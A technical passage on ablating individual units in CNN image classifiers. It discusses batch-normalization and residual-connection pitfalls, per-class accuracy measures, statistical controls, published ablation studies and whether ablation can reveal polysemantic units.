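Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, remove a unit by setting its weights and its constant to zero. This works in AlexNet, an early classifier, because a filter with no weights and no constant outputs zero. Many later networks add batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output before the next step:

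$$y = \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Setting a filter's weights to zero may not set the unit's activation to zero if batch normalization follows the filter. Batch normalization converts the filter's output $u$ to $y = \gamma(u - \mu)/\sigma + \beta$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $u$ during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. When the weights are zero, $u$ is zero, but $y$ is $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$. With the invented values $\gamma = 1.5$, $\mu = -0.8$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the unit has an activation of 1.0 at every position of every image.

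Setting $\gamma$ to zero as well leaves $\beta$ in place. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) points out that the next layer still receives this constant. The unit no longer carries information about the image, but its value is arbitrary, left over from training, and later layers may respond to it as if it were a real signal. For this reason, Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2022), who delete channels to make networks smaller in *Domino Saliency Metrics*, set the filter's weights and the channel's normalization parameters to zero together.

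Skip connections cause a different problem. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its own input, channel by channel, and then replaces negative values with zero. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) calls the copied input In, the block's own result Pre and the final output Post:

$$\text{Post} = \max(0,\ \text{In} + \text{Pre})$$

Zeroing the block's last filter removes at most Pre, and the channel still carries In. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) found that channels range from mostly passing their input along to mostly overwriting it, so the importance of this problem varies. In a channel that mostly passes its input along, zeroing Pre changes very little, and we might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the channel. In a channel that overwrites its input, Pre can be negative. If In is 3.0 and Pre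 is −2.5, Post is 0.5, and zeroing Pre raises Post to 3.0, so the intended ablation makes the unit fire six times as strongly.

We avoid both problems by overwriting the activation after the normalization and the addition. Morcos and colleagues stress that they ablate activations, not weights. In a ResNet, overwriting the activation removes the channel's signal at one point, and the next block can add something new to the same channel. Persand and colleagues instead group all the channels that skip connections join and delete them together. That removes too much for our purposes, because it deletes the output of several filters at once and we can't tell which of them a class needed.

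### Measures of the effect

Let $A_c$ be the classifier's accuracy on images of class $c$ before the ablation and $A'_c$ its accuracy afterwards. Zhou and colleagues define three quantities, which for $N$ classes with equal numbers of images are

$$D_c = A_c - A'_c, \qquad D_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c D_c, \qquad D_{\max} = \max_c D_c$$

The effect of removing a unit is measured by the class accuracy drop, the overall accuracy drop and the maximum class accuracy drop. The overall drop can hide large drops in individual classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units from AlexNet barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on some classes.

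A class accuracy drop counts only the images of that class. If the ablated classifier starts to label cabbages as cauliflowers, the cauliflower drop doesn't register it. Bau and colleagues use balanced two-way accuracy, which does. It treats each class as a yes-or-no question and averages two rates:

$$B_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of class-}c\text{ images labelled } c \;+\; \text{share of other images not labelled } c\big)$$

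Always answering no gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. If a classifier recognises 60% of cauliflowers and mislabels 0.2% of other images as cauliflowers, its balanced accuracy $B_c$ is 79.9%. If an ablation cuts the 60% to 40% without changing the 0.2%, $B_c$ falls to 69.9%. Class accuracy therefore drops by 20 points but balanced accuracy drops by 10, so figures from papers that use different measures can't be compared directly.

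In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of an ablation on a class by dividing the class's accuracy after the ablation by its accuracy before. By this measure, a 10-point fall from 20% to 10% is much worse than one from 90% to 80%. They removed groups of channels from ResNet-50, not single units, and compared each target class with another class chosen at random. Removing the 2% of channels most relevant to "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

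All these measures change only when a prediction changes. The average change in a class's logit over that class's images also detects damage too small to change a prediction.

### A worked example in the last layer

For a unit in the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50, we can calculate the change in logit without rerunning anything. Each logit is the weighted sum of average activations from the first section, and *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses this design to trace a class score back to regions of the image. Setting unit $k$ to zero deletes its term from the sum and leaves the others alone:

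$$\Delta z_c = -W_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k$$

Replacing the unit with its mean $m_k$ gives $-W_{ck}(\bar{a}_k - m_k)$ instead.

The clock-and-cauliflower unit, pictures and logits in the example below are invented. The unit has weights of 0.8 for "wall clock", 0.5 for "analog clock", 0.1 for "barometer", 0.6 for "cauliflower" and 0.2 for "broccoli".

| Picture | Unit's average activation | Logit of the correct class | Logit of the runner-up | Prediction after zeroing |
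|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp wall clock | 2.0 | 14.0 → 12.4 | analog clock: 11.5 → 10.5 | wall clock |
| Blurred wall clock | 2.0 | 9.0 → 7.4 | barometer: 8.0 → 7.8 | barometer |
| Cauliflower | 1.5 | 12.0 → 11.1 | broccoli: 9.5 → 9.2 | cauliflower |

Ablating the unit lowers the wall clock logit by 1.6 in both clock pictures, but changes the prediction only in the blurred one. The ablation reduces the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$ by $(W_{yk} - W_{jk})\,\bar{a}_k$, and the rival overtakes only if this reduction exceeds the original lead. The reduction is 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 for the sharp clock, which is less than its lead of 2.5, and 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4 for the blurred clock, which is more than its lead of 1.0.

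Suppose the test set has 50 wall clocks, six of them blurred like the one in the table, and 50 cauliflowers like the one in the table, and that the classifier gets all 100 right before ablation. Ablating the unit lowers accuracy by 12 points for wall clocks and zero for cauliflowers. It also lowers the cauliflower logit by 0.9 on every cauliflower image, but this doesn't affect accuracy because no other class has a logit close to that of "cauliflower". Someone who measured only accuracy would therefore classify this as a clock unit.

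A fall in a logit can also be meaningless. If the unit had the same weight for every class, zeroing it would lower all the logits equally, and the probabilities wouldn't change. The change in a class's logit therefore needs to be compared with the changes for other classes on the same images.

In the same example, mean replacement also creates false signals. If the unit's mean is 0.1, replacing its activation on a dog picture where it outputs zero raises the "wall clock" logit by 0.08 and the "cauliflower" logit by 0.06. Setting the unit to zero would leave that picture's logits unchanged.

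The formula doesn't apply to AlexNet or VGG-16, which have further nonlinear layers between the last convolution and the logits, or to a unit such as 4e:55, which has two more modules after it. In these cases we have to rerun the network or estimate the effect. One way to estimate it is to multiply the unit's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes. In the last layer of ResNet-50, this gives exactly $W_{ck}\bar{a}_k$. In earlier layers the gradient may change as the activation falls to zero, and Li and Janson warn that such local estimates can misjudge a component's importance. Melander and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging gradients over ten steps. A method like this can quickly screen thousands of units for ones worth ablating.

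### How large a drop can chance produce?

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image accounts for 2 percentage points of class accuracy, and a 10-point drop corresponds to five images. The network produces the same output for the same image every time, so rerunning it adds no noise. The uncertainty comes from whether these 50 images represent the class and, above all, from how we chose which class to examine.

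An ablation that slightly disturbs the network, without targeting any particular class, can still cause a large accuracy drop in one class by chance. Suppose each image has an independent 1% chance of changing from right to wrong. With 50 images per class, the average class loses half an image. Across 1,000 classes, however, at least one class loses four or more images, a drop of at least 8 points, in about four ablations out of five. In about one in seven, some class loses five or more. In a layer of 512 such units, roughly 70 would have a maximum class accuracy drop of at least 10 points, and a person who looked at the worst class for each could probably think of an explanation for some of them.

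This problem is smaller with larger test sets. Zhou and colleagues had 200 validation images per class for Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. A 10-point drop for one class is therefore 20 images, which a disturbance of this kind would almost never produce.

For a single class, McNemar's test compares the number of images that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If the ablation had no systematic effect on the class, each changed image would be equally likely to go either way. If five images change and all go from right to wrong, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is weak evidence even for a class chosen in advance. For the worst of 1,000 classes, the usual corrections for multiple tests require a p-value below 0.05/1,000, which takes at least 16 changed images, all going from right to wrong, or a drop of 32 points.

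Choosing the classes on one set of images and testing them on another is far easier than testing all 1,000 classes. Bau and colleagues choose units this way, ranking them by their effect on a class in the training images and then measuring the damage on validation images. The same approach works for finding the classes that one unit affects. ImageNet has over a thousand training images per class, so we can use them to find the three classes that ablation harms most, then test only those three on the validation images. With three tests instead of 1,000, seven changed predictions, all from right to wrong, are enough to detect an effect, which is a drop of 14 points. A class that ranked high by luck will usually fall back towards the average on the validation images. The classifier tends to be more confident about training images, so fewer predictions will change there, but ranking the classes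 by change in logit partly avoids this problem.

### Random units and random directions

A significant drop shows that the ablation harmed the class, but removing almost any other unit might have harmed it too. To check this, one can remove other units and measure the effect on the same class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used this control in an audio model trained to recognise many kinds of sound. Removing neurons associated with particular emotions in speech lowered accuracy for anger and happiness, while removing random neurons caused smaller changes scattered across the classes.

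Random units are a fair control only if they are about as active as the unit being tested. Removing a unit that doesn't activate on clock pictures can't change how the network classifies them, even if removing other active units would.

Zhou and colleagues also compared units with random directions. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Ablating single units caused larger maximum class accuracy drops than ablating these mixtures. The comparison accounts well for the effect of selecting the worst-affected class, because the same selection is made for units and mixtures. However, it doesn't equalise the amount of activation removed. Some units are much more active than others, and a random mixture tends to even out these differences, so the largest drops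 for units may partly reflect how much activation was removed.

### Perturbations of the same size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for size. They studied a different architecture, MambaVision, which combines attention, the mechanism behind transformers, with a newer type of layer called Mamba. They also ablated much larger components, whole blocks with many channels each.

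The ablation replaced a block's output with its mean, which amounts to adding a perturbation to the signal. The control added the same perturbation with its channels shuffled, so that it had the same size and entered at the same place but no longer corresponded to what the block computed. Accuracy was measured on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged over ten shuffles. If the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the shuffled one, the additional loss comes from the content of the block.

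In the smallest MambaVision, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, and the shuffled perturbations lowered it by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Removing the block with the largest effect lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and shuffling that perturbation lowered it by 1.29. This block would have seemed the most important in an ordinary ablation study, but accuracy fell mainly because any disturbance of that size does harm at that position.

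The test does detect effects of content in other networks. In DeiT-Small, a transformer, the damage from real and shuffled ablations differed significantly in seven of 12 layers, and the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points. MambaVision differs partly because ablating its blocks does so little damage. Relative to that damage, content affected accuracy about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another transformer. The MambaVision result therefore doesn't mean that ablations in general measure only fragility, and it isn't direct evidence about convolutional units.

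The choice of measure also affected the conclusions. The real and shuffled ablations had different effects on the probability of the correct class, but almost the same effect on its rank among the 1,000 classes. Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks changed how confident the network was but not which classes it ranked highest. For one block, the real ablation lowered accuracy more than the shuffled one did, but lowered log-probability less.

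Their control has to be adapted for a single unit, which has only one channel and so nothing to shuffle. In the last layer of a ResNet, removing the same amount of activation from another unit $j$ would change the logit of class $c$ by $-W_{cj}\bar{a}_k$, so the control amounts to checking whether $W_{ck}$ is large compared with the class's other weights. The invented unit's weight of 0.8 for "wall clock" would stand out if most units had weights near 0.05, but not if they had weights near 0.7.

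As a control in earlier layers, we can zero other units that are about as active on the same clock pictures, one at a time. This is gentler than adding a random perturbation of the same size across many channels, which would push some activations below zero. The later layers have never received negative activations, so the perturbation might do more damage than the ablation for that reason alone. We need to zero several units because a single draw can mislead. In Swin-T's first block, content appeared to account for 1.65 points of damage in a single shuffle, but 0.32 when averaged over ten shuffles.

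## Which classes lose accuracy when one unit is removed?

Removing a single unit from an image classifier often greatly reduces accuracy on one or two classes and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Experiments between 2018 and 2020 established this. They grew out of a disagreement about whether units that favour one class matter to a network at all.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether a unit that responds mainly to one class is more important than a unit that responds to everything. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

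$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that activates for only one class. At an index of 0.22, $\mu_{max}$ is about 56% higher than $\mu_{-max}$.

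They then ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. After each ablation they recorded how much the loss rose over the whole test set. (The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.)

Removing the most selective units did not raise the loss the most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

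Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, "may be misleading". They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not visual features, so the result might not extend to units that detect a feature. This caveat matters for polysemantic units, which are defined by the features they respond to.

The index can't identify polysemantic units either. A unit that fires equally for two unrelated classes and never for any other scores 0.8 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, it scores 0.998, nearly the same as a unit that fires for only one class. A "highly selective" ImageNet unit may therefore respond to one class or to several.

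### The same ablations, class by class

Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet and on Places, ablated single units, and looked at the effect on each class separately.

The leading example is unit 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. The images that activate it most strongly show beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Each class has 200 validation images, so the network misclassified 46 more youth hostels and 30 more bedrooms. The overall fall of 0.2 points is about 146 of the 73,000 images, so these two classes account for roughly half of it, allowing for rounding.

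They describe several other units in the same way:

| What the unit's strongest images show | Training data | Classes that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Beds | Places | Youth hostel (23 points), bedroom (15 points) |
| Waterfalls | Places | Waterfall (50 points), fountain, hot spring |
| Trade signs on a white background | ImageNet | Ambulance, tow truck, pop bottle |
| Wheels | ImageNet | Classes of object with prominent wheels |

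These examples are hand-picked, but the pattern holds across the layer. Removing a single conv5 unit from the Places network lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units, and the largest drop was 50 points. No single unit's removal from the three plotted convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. With this many test images, chance alone would almost never produce a 10-point drop.

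The two papers' results are compatible. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and doesn't affect any other class, while removing another lowers accuracy on each of the 365 classes by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. By that measure, the unselective unit is over three times as important, although no class depends on it much. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy and the more it lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

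In the random-rotation control described earlier, removing a single unit reduced the worst-affected class's accuracy more than removing a random mixture of units did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last stage of ResNet-18. Overall accuracy differed in the same direction, but the gap was so small that it was visible only when the graph's scale was magnified a thousand times.

### Removing units one after another

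A class can also depend on several units. To find them, Zhou and colleagues removed units from conv5 one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered a given class's accuracy most. Average accuracy started at about 50%, and removing five units chosen this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing units at random made a negligible difference.

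The comparison probably somewhat overstates the effect of removing the chosen units. The paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose them, and searching at every step for the unit whose removal lowers accuracy most will pick up some losses specific to those 200 images. The random sequences involve no search, so their losses aren't inflated in this way. This probably doesn't explain most of a 40-point gap, though.

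### Can selectivity predict which class will suffer?

Removing a unit that responds most to bedrooms might reduce accuracy most on bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues tested predictions of this kind. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting points and, for every conv5 unit, found the class that lost the most accuracy when that unit was removed. Then they fitted a simple statistical model to three of the copies and used it to predict the worst-hit class for units in the other two.

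The model named the right class 38.1% of the time when given a unit's selectivity for every class, and 38.7% of the time when given the overlap between the unit's activation and each of 1,198 labelled visual concepts. Combining several kinds of information raised this only to 39.1%. A random guess among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, so we can infer a good deal about a unit's use from its responses, although the model was still wrong for about six units in ten.

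Some of those errors are harmless. If removing a bed unit lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points in one network and on bedrooms by 23 points in another, the worst-hit class differs although the unit's role is much the same. Still, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also highlight that the class that loses accuracy isn't always the class the unit selects for. Even for units that look simple, the response claim can be true when the use claim is false, so identifying the class a unit responds to most is no substitute for an ablation.

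### Classes that gain accuracy

Accuracy on a few classes rose slightly when a given unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between these classes and what the unit detects, and left out the details. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that removing neurons with class-specific features can help the network detect an unrelated class.

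The classes that gained accuracy when a bed unit was removed were unrelated to bedrooms. Removing the unit could help classes that the network confuses with bedrooms. For example, if the unit fires weakly for a sofa in a picture of a lobby, it raises the score for "bedroom", and removing it may let the network choose the correct class. This effect should not produce gains in unrelated classes, but with 365 classes, we would expect small gains in a few of them by chance.

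Leavitt and Morcos suggest that such gains often offset the losses and keep overall accuracy steady. The gains may contribute, but the number of classes is enough to explain most of why overall accuracy stays steady.

### How training changes the damage

The size of these losses depends partly on the training method. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, the network's accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit lowered accuracy less in the classes it affected most.

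Dropout had a larger effect. It switches off a random selection of units during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Switching off a random half of the conv5 units in each training batch greatly reduced the largest losses in class accuracy across the whole layer, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept. The network's accuracy was 2% lower. Removing units from conv4, the layer before, now did more damage, which suggests that class-specific information had partly moved there.

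Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to have less selective units, by adding a term to the loss that penalises the average selectivity index. In ResNet-20, reducing average selectivity from 0.22 by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on test accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. Their tests suggest that the selectivity hadn't merely moved into combinations of units. Accuracy fell rapidly when they instead trained for more selectivity than usual.

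So a network doesn't need selective units to classify well. This doesn't contradict the result for the bed unit, since one network can depend on a unit that a differently trained network would do without. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can show how losing a selective unit affects a trained network, but not whether the network had to learn one. That limitation doesn't affect the use claim, which is about one unit in one trained network.

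### Ski resorts in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues asked how much of a class's accuracy comes from a few units. They used VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained on the 365 Places classes, and focused on the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5_3. They labelled each unit with the visual concept, out of 1,825, that best overlapped its activation.

For every class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed units in groups:

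| Units removed from conv5_3 | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other pictures that it correctly does not label "ski resort". Removing units mainly lowers the first share, so balanced accuracy understates the damage. The intact network gets 46.7% of pictures wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the classes, only about 0.1% of other pictures would be labelled "ski resort". The second share would then be close to 100%, and the intact network's balanced accuracy of 81.4% would mean that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Without the four units, out of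 512, it recognises about 28%, a drop of around 35 percentage points, and without the 20 it recognises about 7%.

The result generalises well beyond ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important units for each class in turn left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, close to guessing. The units were ranked using separate images, so the way they were chosen doesn't explain the drop.

They also report that overall accuracy is "hardly affected" by removing the 20 ski-resort units. Zhou and colleagues' warning about averages applies here too. A fall of 0.7 points over 365 classes adds up to about 255 points of class accuracy, and ski resorts account for only about 56 of them. The other 200 or so could be half a point from every class, or 20 points from each of ten classes. Places also includes "ski slope" and "snowfield", which would presumably lose accuracy without a snow detector too. We can't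 tell from these figures how specific the damage was.

### Keeping only twenty units

The last row of the table shows the reverse test, which kept the 20 most important units and removed the other 492. Balanced accuracy on ski resorts fell by only 3.7 points, to 77.7%, and the average fall across all classes was 3.6 points. The researchers take this to mean that the network gets most of its accuracy on a class from a small number of units.

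However, the 77.7% doesn't mean the same thing as the 81.4%. With 492 units gone, the network gets 97.9% of all pictures wrong, and it may label many of those pictures "ski resort" if the remaining units detect snow and mountains. The two shares in the average must add up to 155.4%. The possibilities therefore range from recognising every ski resort but also giving that label to 44.6% of all other pictures, to recognising 55.4% of ski resorts and never giving that label to another picture.

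Either way, the 20 units carry information that separates ski resorts from other scenes, but only the second possibility resembles what the intact network does. Reporting the two shares separately would show which possibility is correct. The test that removes the 20 units doesn't have this problem, because the rest of the network keeps working almost normally.

Bau and colleagues found further support for their ablation ranking in adversarial attacks, which alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the prediction. One attack changed the prediction for a ski resort to "bedroom". It lowered the activation of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised that of units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activation changed most were those ranked most important to the original class and to the false one. This match would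 be unlikely if the ranking were meaningless, but an attack changes many units at once, so it doesn't establish the effect of any single unit.

### Units that many classes need

The units that were among the four most important for many classes were also the most interpretable, meaning their activation overlapped best with a single labelled concept. Units that were important for only one class or none matched concepts less well.

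In this network, units that matter to many classes seem to detect a feature those classes share more often than they are polysemantic, although the next section discusses how far one can infer a unit's features from the classes it affects. A tree detector, for example, is useful for parks, forests and ski resorts, and "tree" describes it well. If a unit mattered to many classes because it detected many unrelated things, no single concept should fit it well.

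The finding is a trend across units, so individual units may be exceptions. It also counts only the four most important units for each class, which gives 1,460 slots for 512 units, or just under three per unit. A polysemantic unit that ranked sixth for cats and seventh for cars would not count as important to either class.

### Removing groups of similar filters

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for class-specific damage in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. They removed filters in groups rather than singly. Each filter in turn was grouped with the filters in the same layer that had the most similar weights, and each group made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the layer.

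Removing larger groups of filters reduced accuracy more, and two of the 16 convolutional layers were much more sensitive than the rest. The effect of ablating a layer also differed between classes. One class lost more accuracy than others when 10% of the filters were removed from either of two early layers, but less than others when they were removed from one of the two most sensitive layers. Most classes lost accuracy, but some gained it, especially after small ablations in layers that mattered little overall.

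The network uses batch normalization. Meyes and colleagues describe setting the filters' weights and constants to zero, but they don't mention the normalization parameters. The leftover constant signals described in the previous section may therefore cause some of the damage and some of the difference between layers.

In a small, fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, removing one unit from the first hidden layer lowered accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each, while removing another mainly affected the digit 1. With both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had classified correctly after either removal alone. The layer has only 20 units, though, so each is a far larger part of the network than one of 512 convolutional units.

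Some classes are also more fragile than others, regardless of which units are removed. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) found large differences between classes when it removed randomly chosen units from a small convolutional network and averaged each class's change in accuracy over 100 random selections. A fragile class will be among the worst affected by the removal of many individual units, including units that have nothing to do with it. This is another reason to compare each unit with others that are equally active.

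### More recent ablations

Later studies have often returned to overall measures. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) ranks the channels of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1, by how well their activations separate the classes. It reports that removing the lowest-ranked 74% didn't affect mean average precision on ImageNet, a summary of performance over all the classes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* ablates neurons one at a time, but ranks them by their effect on overall accuracy, to test whether the neurons with the largest weights rank highest. These measures are sensible for making a network smaller, but the waterfall unit would look dispensable by them.

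Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, chose channels by the part of the image they emphasise. Shu's method turns each channel in the last stage of a network into a picture by sending its activation back through the network to the pixels and correcting its scale along the way. Most of these pictures show the whole scene, but some are brighter in one region.

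For the ablation, Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman, a breed of cat, and ranked the channels by the share of their picture's energy that fell inside the tail. Shu then set channels to zero in that order on every Birman test image, and recorded the average probability that the network gave to "Birman":

| Share of channels removed | Most tail-focused first | Random order | Least tail-focused first |
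|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking carried over to other Birmans even though it came from a single photograph. When 70% of channels are removed, both ranked orders remove the middle 40%, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.88 comes from the 30% at either end of the ranking. The network is also highly redundant, since it still gives the right answer a probability of 0.83 after losing a random 70% of its last-stage channels.

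The experiment doesn't show whether the damage was specific to Birmans. Shu reports the probability of only one class, and the same channels might matter just as much for Siamese cats or dogs. The tail-focused channels may also be more active on Birmans than the other channels are, in which case removing them takes away more signal. Because even the smaller groups reported here contain 40% of the channels, we can't infer the effect of removing any single unit.

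### Ablating units already identified as polysemantic

Morcos, Zhou, Bau and their colleagues did not set out to test polysemantic units. They ablated every unit in a layer, or the units most important to a class, and then described the interesting ones by a single concept. They probably ablated many polysemantic units. If the 31% rate that *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* found by manual inspection also held for AlexNet's conv5, about 80 of its 256 units would be polysemantic. But nobody identified those units in advance, so the published results don't show whether removing one lowers accuracy on classes from both of the groups it appears to respond to.

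Studies that identify polysemantic units tend not to measure which classes lose accuracy when a unit is removed. For example, the patch swaps in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* test only what a unit responds to.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) seems to come closest to the missing experiment. It introduces MILAN, a system that writes a short caption for each unit, and uses the captions to sort the units of ResNet-18 into groups. It then removes more and more units from a group and tracks accuracy on ImageNet. The captions in one group contain words with very different meanings, which is roughly what we would expect for polysemantic units. Removing these units hurt accuracy substantially less than removing random ones. Removing units whose captions contain many adjectives hurt it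 more.

This might mean that the network makes little use of polysemantic units, but there are other explanations. A caption such as "snow on roofs" can combine dissimilar words without describing two features. Units with such captions are also more common in late layers, and Morcos and colleagues found in all three of their networks that ablations did less damage in late layers than in early ones. Drawing the random units from the same layers would remove that difference. The paper also measures only overall accuracy, which could easily hide large losses in one or two classes.

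A per-class version of this test would take little compute. Bau and colleagues have published their code, trained networks and data, including 100 validation images for each of the 365 classes. Removing each of the 512 units in conv5_3 in turn and testing on all 36,500 images would take about 18.7 million runs, but each run needs to recompute only the few layers after conv5_3. It would be harder to decide beforehand, from tests on images, which units are polysemantic and which classes should be affected by removing each one.

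## If unrelated classes suffer, does the unit carry unrelated features?

A unit may carry only one feature even if ablating it hurts unrelated classes. If zeroing a unit lowers accuracy on both digital clocks and cauliflowers, the unit must have been firing on pictures of both, because zeroing a unit that is already at zero changes nothing. But the ablation doesn't show what in those pictures made it fire. The unit might respond to both digits and florets, or to one visual feature that appears in pictures of both classes.

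Classes that seem unrelated may well share a feature that the unit detects. The trade-sign unit that Zhou and colleagues removed mattered most to ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which often carry lettering. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes tend to match a single concept well, which also suggests that shared features are common.

### Two units with the same ablation profile

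A toy example shows why more ablations of the same kind wouldn't help. Take two classifiers that are identical except for one unit, called P in one and Q in the other. The layer before contains three detectors, which output 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent: $h$ for dark round holes, $r$ for pitched roofs and $m$ for mouthpieces. The two units are

$$a_P = \max(0,\ 2h), \qquad a_Q = \max(0,\ 2r + 2m)$$

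In the test images, every birdhouse has a hole and a roof, every ocarina has holes and a mouthpiece, and no other picture has any of these. Both units therefore activate at 2 on every birdhouse and ocarina, and at 0 on everything else. P detects one feature that the two classes share, while Q detects two unrelated features.

Suppose both units have the same outgoing weights, 0.7 to "birdhouse" and 0.7 to "ocarina". By the linear formula for the last layer, zeroing either unit lowers the correct logit by 1.4 on each of these pictures. The same predictions change in both classifiers, so every measure of the damage is equal. The same images also activate both units most strongly. Replacing the activation with a mean instead of zero doesn't distinguish the units either, because they have the same mean.

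No score computed from ablation results can therefore distinguish P from Q. For example, if we call a unit polysemantic when removing it harms a second, unrelated class about as much as the first, P and Q get the same score, and P counts as polysemantic although it detects only holes. Such a score measures how many classes depend on the unit, not how many features the unit detects.

Interventions on the units' inputs do distinguish them. "Cutting" an input here means setting the weight from one detector to the unit to zero:

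| Intervention | P on birdhouses | P on ocarinas | Q on birdhouses | Q on ocarinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero the unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the hole detector | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut the roof detector | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cut the mouthpiece detector | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paint over the holes in the pictures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No cut makes P respond to one class but not the other. When we cut the roof detector, Q stops responding to birdhouses but still responds to ocarinas, and the reverse happens when we cut the mouthpiece detector. Editing the pictures instead of the network also distinguishes the two units. A photograph of a roofless birdhouse would do so without any intervention, but photographs seldom vary one feature at a time.

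A real unit takes input from hundreds of other units, and nobody has labelled them "hole" or "roof". To use this test, we first need a way to find which inputs drive the unit on which pictures.

### Comparing a unit's inputs on two classes

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) does this with class labels, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

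They begin by finding units that matter to more than one class. For an image $x$ of class $t$, the attribution $A_c(x)$ of unit $c$ is its activation times the gradient of the class's logit, which in this layer is just the unit's term in the weighted sum. The unit counts as relevant to the class if

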